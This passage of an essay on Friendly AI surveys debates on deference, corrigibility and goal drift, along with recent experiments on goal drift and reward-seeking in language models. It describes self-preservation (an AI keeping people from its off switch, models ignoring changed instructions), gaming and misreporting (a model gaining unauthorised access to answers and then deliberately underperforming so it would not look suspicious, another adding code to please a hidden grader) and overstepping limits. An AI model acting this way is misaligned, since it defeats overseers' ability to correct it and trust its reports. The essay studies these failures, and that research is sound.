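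Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that decides whether to ask a question by estimating how much the answer would help. The simulated user it has to help differs from its model of the user, as a real person would. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on requests that leave out important information, with users who will put only limited effort into answering questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to both learn good strategies over many rounds.

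### Caring about the right thing

A hostile AI also has reasons to learn. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that these include reasons to learn our values. Learning what people want makes an AI more Friendly only if it already wants to help them.

An AI could be uncertain about its goal and still have the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a good reason to ask us what that colour is, but once we answer "red", it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that attaching probabilities to supergoals would not be enough to make an AI safe. If a programmer's message can change the probabilities, the AI may treat getting the right message as its real goal.

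Yudkowsky answered that an AI needs some correct ideas about Friendliness to begin with, much as a seed AI needs some working code before it can improve the rest. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, thinks that having an AI learn human values is still a great advance on trying to specify them directly. He compares it to writing a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he did not think anyone knew a rule that would work.

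### Misreading people

An AI that learns from behaviour also needs to know how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. The Astral Codex Ten essay went through several rewrites, during which its author frowned and sometimes cursed the keyboard. An observer who assumed that people always do what they want might conclude that the author enjoyed this.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how wrong it can be to assume that people act efficiently. Simulated builders trained only to complete a house finished about 80 per cent of it in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25 per cent. An assistant that expected such efficiency could easily misread a person's pauses and detours. The researchers predicted people's actions better, and built better assistants, by combining records of real players with some planning.

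A mistaken model can also make an AI impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks to make one of two shapes. After two blocks, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot is 70 per cent confident that the person wants B, but she wants A, so she puts her block at the side.

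The robot assumes that people just build what they want without trying to communicate, so it expects someone who wanted A to always put the block at the side, and someone who wanted B to do so half the time. When she puts it there, the robot's confidence in B falls only to 54 per cent, and it finishes shape B. Putting the block on top would not have helped her, since that would have ruled out A. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in B, nothing she does on her turn can stop it from building B.

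Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solved this with a robot that expects the person to choose her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot works this out in one turn, whatever it believed at the start. Someone who wanted B but put a block at the side without thinking would presumably get A. The researchers argue that people can still steer such a robot more easily, because it responds more to what they do. But the robot has only two shapes to consider, and a Friendly AI would have to interpret people whose wishes are much harder to list.

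### Deference after learning

The woman's AI stopped asking once it was 99 per cent sure of her answer. Yudkowsky and others at his institute think this is a general problem. If an AI lets people correct it only because they know something it doesn't, it will have no reason to let them once it has learned what they know.

They call this the problem of fully updated deference, and it may arise long before the AI has finished learning. An AI might expect to achieve 40 per cent of what people want if it acts on its best guess, and expect people to achieve 60 per cent on their own if it lets them switch it off. If those were its only options, it would let them switch it off. But if it could keep them away from the switch, study them for a year and then achieve 95 per cent, it would prefer to do that.

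Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends their model to cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer to her. Simple remedies, such as giving the person more information or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

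Russell replied in the Astral Codex Ten discussion that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. He also pointed out that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so the AI has a reason to ask permission for that too if it might do any harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line. If the AI's final idea of human values is slightly wrong, but it still gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they will probably be much better off than without it.

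Yudkowsky answered that an AI may stop learning long before it is certain, because it stops once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. It will then act on the average of the goals it still thinks possible. He expects that average to be disastrous under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write. Russell's 99.9 per cent measures how much people get, but an AI could agree with us on 999 questions out of 1,000 and still ruin everything if it was wrong about whether we wanted to be awake.

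Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. If it could, people would most need the off switch when the AI was most certain they didn't need it. Otherwise, an AI that stops asking is like a doctor who knows her patient's wishes very well.

Yudkowsky's 2001 scheme is open to the same objection. He wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was, so he expected it to outgrow its reliance on them. But an AI with a faulty idea of Friendliness might also outgrow that reliance.

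Designers could try to separate the AI's willingness to stop from the rest of what it learns. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats instructions to shut down as part of an assistance game. It requires people's preferences about shutdown to be independent of their preferences about the AI's other actions. The AI then couldn't conclude, from people wanting clean streets, that they want it to keep running so it can clean them. It would still have to interpret the instructions correctly.

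### A means or part of the goal

Yudkowsky classed learning about Friendliness as a subgoal, but an unusual one. An AI's current description of Friendliness can give it a reason to study chemistry, because the description mentions pain and chemistry leads to painkillers. But the description can't give the AI a reason to check the description itself. Yudkowsky held that this reason must come from real Friendliness, and he suggested thinking of this learning, metaphorically, as serving "the currently unknown supergoal content".

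A Friendly AI would ask, watch and read only as a means to Friendliness. If someone gave it a complete and correct account of what people want, it would accept, stop asking questions and not miss them. But if someone offered to make it permanently certain that its current account was right, it should refuse unless it had no serious doubt left, even if the certainty would save a lot of time. Accepting would replace its goal of helping people with the goal of matching that account.

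Learning about Friendliness is therefore a subgoal, but being open to correction by evidence is part of having the goal of Friendliness. Similarly, a doctor can want to help her patients without knowing any chemistry, but not without caring whether her treatment is good for them.

This gives an AI no reason to love knowledge in general, since it only has to care about evidence that bears on what helps people. But that evidence can include a great deal: Fred's AI had to find out where a diamond was, and an AI that wanted to know whether people would be happier living for 500 years might need to learn some biology before it could ask them.

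## Whether learning would remain subordinate to Friendliness

A Friendly AI may have to learn chemistry, biology and the wishes of millions of people, and a young seed AI might do little except learn for years. Even if it began by learning only for people's sake, it might harm them through research meant to help them. It might also become so practised at research, and so unpractised at judging what helps people, that it did research out of habit, whether or not it helped anyone. Or its idea of Friendliness might change a little each time it rewrote itself, until its research served some other goal.

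### The Riemann hypothesis and the solar system

Minsky's story about the Goldbach conjecture was an early example of research that harms people. In Yudkowsky's 2001 version of a subgoal stomp, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on it. The example is about what an AI would be willing to do for a proof, even if the proof turns out to need little computing.

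In a cleanly causal goal system, the AI wants the proof only because somebody asked for it and granting requests is usually Friendly. Suppose the proof is worth as much as helping 1,000 patients. Converting the solar system to get it would be extremely undesirable, because that would kill about eight billion people, including the person who made the request. Yudkowsky compared choosing such a plan to putting your shoes on before your socks. An AI that did so would be mistaken about what leads to what, rather than valuing mathematics above people.

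An AI can still make that kind of error. It might judge the plan only by how soon it would produce a proof, because it has not used the computing power needed to trace the other consequences. Or it might not know enough about people to realise that the plan would hurt them. No AI can trace every consequence of every action, so Yudkowsky proposed checks that take little computing power, which the AI would use to decide when to look further. One check is how much matter an action would affect. The AI would investigate a plan to use up a planet far more thoroughly than a plan to move a pencil.

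That check would catch the plan to convert the solar system but miss a lethal virus, since a sample of the virus weighs far less than a pencil. An AI that studied biology would need other checks, such as one on anything that can copy itself, and someone would have to think of them before they were needed.

Yudkowsky also expected such mistakes to become rarer as the AI became more intelligent. He argued that an AI able to take the solar system apart should notice that people live in it, and that if it were prone to such errors, its programmers would first see many harmless ones in the laboratory. This argument is reasonable if the AI improves slowly and evenly. But Yudkowsky also told designers to prepare for an AI that outgrew them within weeks or hours, which would leave little time to observe harmless mistakes. An AI might also be very good at engineering but bad at foreseeing what people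 would object to.

The catastrophe would need no error if the programmers made the proof itself a supergoal. Yudkowsky said this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The AI would then lack the context that somebody wants to hear the answer and that nobody wants it enough to kill for it. It might keep checking the proof after finding it, as Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and use up Jupiter to do so.

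A subgoal can also outlast its purpose. Suppose a well-designed AI orders 10,000 computers to help find a proof, and then a mathematician finds one first. The computers are no longer desirable for that purpose, but they will keep arriving if the AI fails to update every plan that involved them. Yudkowsky listed such delays in updating among the causes of subgoal stomps. His remedy was for the AI to check the whole chain from a subgoal back to its supergoal. In a footnote, he considered an AI that had permanently achieved its only goal. It might go quiet, act at random or keep pursuing any subgoals it had failed to cancel.

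### Skill that gathers around the means

Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of a slower change with the chess problem of September 2000. An AI would become skilled at its subgoals, while the links from them to Friendliness remained "crystalline and brittle". For example, an AI that made a million decisions a day about its laboratory and ten about what people want would have 365 million chances a year to learn about research and only 3,650 to learn about Friendliness.

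Fabulich welcomed the prospect that the subgoals might take over. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of habit. An AI that often does something will develop shortcuts for doing it, and it may use a shortcut where it does not apply. In his example, a programmer asks the AI for the time over eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to starting with "six", answers "six-thirteen".

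Research habits could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an AI has learned to run another test whenever a result surprises it. A patient with an hour to live has a surprising blood result, and the AI orders a test that takes two hours. The AI has applied a good rule in a situation it doesn't suit, even though it does not value the test more than the patient.

Yudkowsky proposed relying on the AI's own reasons for avoiding such mistakes. He thought it should keep track of where each shortcut came from, so that it could drop the shortcut when the original reason no longer applied. It should also try to predict where its habits would fail, and quickly check actions that a human would perform by reflex. He worried much more about habits in how the AI changed its own goal system, because they could cause a catastrophe. He wanted the AI to think through every such decision consciously and at length.

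This remedy works only if the AI can recognise a failure. It can check the time against a clock, but to see that it has been doing too much research and too little nursing, it has to know a lot about what its patients need. It would lack that knowledge if most of its experience came from research. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to practise dealing with people, and that practice would also help it notice its bad habits.

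People often asked him what would happen if the AI found curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. He thought the question made sense for a human but not for an AI. When a person works on a puzzle, bursts of pleasure strengthen the thoughts that led to them, and the person may start to seek the pleasure. The AI he had in mind would choose whatever it predicted would best serve Friendliness. Success at a puzzle might lead it to spend more computing power on a useful method, but would not make puzzles more valuable. If "interesting" meant a second measure of value, he couldn't see where the AI would get it.

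He added that the idea of a thought having strength might not make sense "outside of neural networks". The leading AI systems are now neural networks, and training strengthens whatever patterns in them led to success. His answer may be right about the design he proposed, but it is much less reassuring about these systems.

### Small errors that add up

Goertzel described a different danger in March 2002. An AI that rewrites itself to stay Friendly might make a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use this worse judgment to guide the next rewrite, which might make its judgment worse again. Goertzel thought some error of this kind was almost inevitable. He did not share Yudkowsky's confidence that an AI able to rewrite itself well would reason accurately enough to keep such errors from building up.

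He also thought that the AI's idea of Friendliness could drift even if the AI made no error. In his view, a mind defines every concept partly through its other concepts, so learning about one thing can change the meaning of another. Suppose an AI that is forbidden to kill people studies the brain and comes to regard a perfect recording of someone's mind as that person. The rule's wording would not have changed, but the AI might see no harm in destroying the body and keeping the recording. Philosophers could argue about whether the AI had made a mistake, but many of the people it recorded would object to having their bodies destroyed.

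Designers could add a second goal of never letting the AI's concept of Friendliness change much. Goertzel doubted that even a superhuman system could achieve this, because it would have to preserve the concept's relations to everything else in its mind. Yudkowsky opposed such a goal because it would also protect any mistakes in the AI's current description of Friendliness.

In his reply of 3 May 2002, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would make choices about how it changed. Someone looking at a successful design should see "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself", and anyone who saw only random drift would miss the forces guiding the changes. *Creating Friendly AI* gives an example of such a force. If somebody replaced a seed AI's fast sorting program with a slow one, the AI would restore the fast one when it noticed. If somebody also deleted its memory of the fast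 program, the AI would eventually reinvent the program. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that wanted to be Friendly would eventually invent the features that kept it Friendly.

Some invented figures show how much correction could matter. Suppose each rewrite adds one unit of error to the AI's idea of Friendliness. If the errors all push in the same direction, the AI will be 1,000 units off after 1,000 rewrites. If their directions are random, they will partly cancel, and the AI will typically be about 32 units off. But if the AI repairs a tenth of its accumulated error before each rewrite, it will always be less than ten units off, even if every error pushes in the same direction.

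However, the errors may damage the judgment the AI uses to find them. Suppose an AI more than eight units off can no longer detect its own errors. Even with the repairs, it would pass that point at the 16th rewrite, and its errors would then build up uncorrected.

The sorting example avoids this difficulty, because the AI can time a sorting program and get the same answer whatever it believes about Friendliness. But it would need to consult people to check its idea of Friendliness. Goertzel wanted the AI to stay in regular contact with Friendly humans, and Yudkowsky wanted it to treat its programmers' statements as evidence. Both proposals work only while the AI gives some weight to what people tell it.

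Yudkowsky's reply therefore assumes an AI that already understands Friendliness well enough to notice its own errors. He acknowledged something similar in the same message, writing that moral arguments can't make an AI Friendly because they work only on an AI that already listens to them. Goertzel was asking what would happen if the builders had got this almost right.

Yudkowsky had told Zero Powers in February that what matters in the long run is how a system changes, not how it starts. He used human morality as an example. He suspected that when our ancestors argued about right and wrong, they were mostly choosing between rationalisations. People now have a large store of past arguments, a better understanding of their own minds, and technology such as contraception, so he thought moral reasoning was starting to matter more than the morality we evolved with. Human goals have drifted badly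 if judged by how many genes we pass on, but they may have improved by the standard of what we now care about. An AI whose idea of Friendliness had moved a long way from ours might also sincerely believe that the change was an improvement.

In the message Yudkowsky replied to in May, Goertzel suspected that nobody would really study the stability of goal systems until they could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Researchers have now started such experiments on language models.

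### When a temporary goal becomes permanent

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents would keep pursuing a means after it had served its purpose. Each agent was a language model managing a simulated investment fund. Its final goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. As a step towards that goal, the researchers instructed it to first maximise profits until it met a target, such as a fund worth $5 billion. It then had to notice that it had met the target, sell its high-emission shares and buy low-emission ones. The researchers tested four models, with 20 random variations of each test.

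All the models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, although some runs began with 64 quarters of pursuing profit.

The models were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost only the right shares after the switch, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old shares it failed to sell. A Friendly AI might similarly start no new research on a disease once it had found a cure, but leave its existing laboratories running.

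To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length. Drift fell in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' past messages with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of these messages grew. This suggests that agents copy whatever they seem to have been doing, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

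If the explanation is right, the drift resembles the mistake of the AI that answered "six-thirteen". But the drift may have been more than a habit of action. In a harder version, the agents also received e-mails and news stories that favoured profit. At the end the researchers asked each agent what its goal was, and in most runs GPT-4o mini named profit or a mixture of the two goals.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave seven newer models a similar fund to manage, this time with profit as the goal and messages that pressed them to care about emissions. None drifted over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

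This could be a problem for a seed AI, since each new version might inherit the last one's notes and unfinished projects. If an earlier version had spent years on number theory, a later one might conclude that number theory was its job. Menon and colleagues gave a similar example. A thorough review of past research is a means to completing a research project, but an agent might mistake the review for the goal.

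The researchers also tested the models in a simulated emergency room. They instructed the models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths in the queue put pressure on the models to put the sickest first. Critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. By the researchers' measure these models had resisted drift, but few people would call this behaviour Friendly, because keeping a goal stable helps people only if the goal is good.

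A stable goal can also be hard to correct. In another test with the investment fund, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 steps to give it the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

In all these tests, the agent's goal came from written instructions. Arike and colleagues pointed out that a model might behave differently if it had acquired its goal during training.

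### Models that try to please their grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader that scores each attempt. A high score is useful to the developers only as a sign that the model did what they wanted, but a model might learn to pursue the score itself. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from a model's behaviour whether it is pursuing the score or what the developers want.

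*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks that made them choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

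| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader would reward. In tests of programming style, the grader might prefer different quotation marks from the users or developers, and the models again tended to side with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little.

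Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. The researchers compared an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with one trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. The ordinary copy shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy trained to cheat shifted by 86.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training.

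The experiment by Højmark and colleagues shows that the models' behaviour had come to depend on approval, which the developers wanted only as a means. It does not show that approval had become a final goal, even in o3. A model might seek approval for its own sake or only to keep some other goal from being changed, and the researchers counted both as reward-seeking.

They also described a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another case, a version of o3 added irrelevant code to its work because a hidden grading file checked for it.

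Both models used what they had found to influence how others would judge their work. Neither case suggests that a model valued knowledge for its own sake. Learning was still a means, but to an end the developers had not intended. An AI designed to be Friendly could fail in the same way, with its learning strictly subordinate to a goal other than Friendliness.

### What varied training favours

Training on a wider range of tasks may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, compares two ways an AI can get a high score. It can develop a separate skill for each task, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and use that strategy on every task.

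Suppose that practice on one task adds three units of strength to the skill for that task and one unit to a general strategy. After training on two tasks, each skill has three units and the general strategy has two. After ten tasks, each skill still has three units, but the general strategy has ten. In the essay's model, training on enough different tasks can make the general strategy stronger than the separate skills, even if it was very rare at first.

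The essay acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that an AI that gets better at a task through a separate skill does not also get better at it through the general strategy. A reader objected that the essay's model should include the resources each approach uses, since thinking about the grader would be a waste if it only added to skills the AI needed anyway. The same reader observed that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably also carries over well between tasks.

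*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for studying such questions. It measures how different training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it across different training pipelines and models. They hope these measurements will help people compare and test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

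Finding things out before acting is also useful in many tasks. If the essay is right that variety favours general strategies, varied training should favour this habit too, as long as the results are worth the time. This fits the finding by Engländer's team that agents tended to become less inquisitive after further training on a narrow range of tasks. But a model could acquire the habit without wanting knowledge for its own sake.

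Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could make two copies of a model and teach one that investigating a certain kind of question helps users, and the other that it never does. If the model investigates only to help users, the second copy should mostly stop investigating those questions. If it also likes finding things out, the second copy should continue when investigating takes little effort.

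Developers cannot easily predict which goal a model will learn from a training task. In one well-known example, developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how an agent's goals carry over to new situations. If an AI always did a lot of research before it earned a reward for helping someone, the research might be more salient than the help. Its training would need to include cases where research helped nobody and cases where the AI could help without doing research.

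### Trained habits and derived subgoals

The experiments tested systems that work very differently from the one Yudkowsky proposed. A cleanly causal goal system drops a subgoal when it no longer predicts any benefit from pursuing it. Training strengthens a model's habits without recording the reasons for them, so the model has no reliable way to drop a habit when the reason no longer applies. The drift in these models is therefore weak evidence that a cleanly causal system would drift.

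The investment tests come closest to Yudkowsky's case because the instructions gave the agents a final goal and explained why they should pursue profit first. GPT-4o mini's failures show that an AI can be told clearly what a subgoal is for and still pursue it too long. But the explanation was only text, and habits from training could keep the network from following it. Yudkowsky wanted the goal system itself to derive and cancel subgoals.

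Developers might nevertheless use a trained model as a seed AI, and that model might have acquired a strong liking for research. Yudkowsky expected a mature seed AI to keep only those features of its design that it could justify by its current goals. If Friendliness were the model's only final goal, it would examine how its liking for research affected people, and might weaken or remove that liking. But if research had become another final goal, the model would have a reason to protect the liking even when it helped no one. Developers would therefore need to find out which was the case before they let the model rewrite itself.
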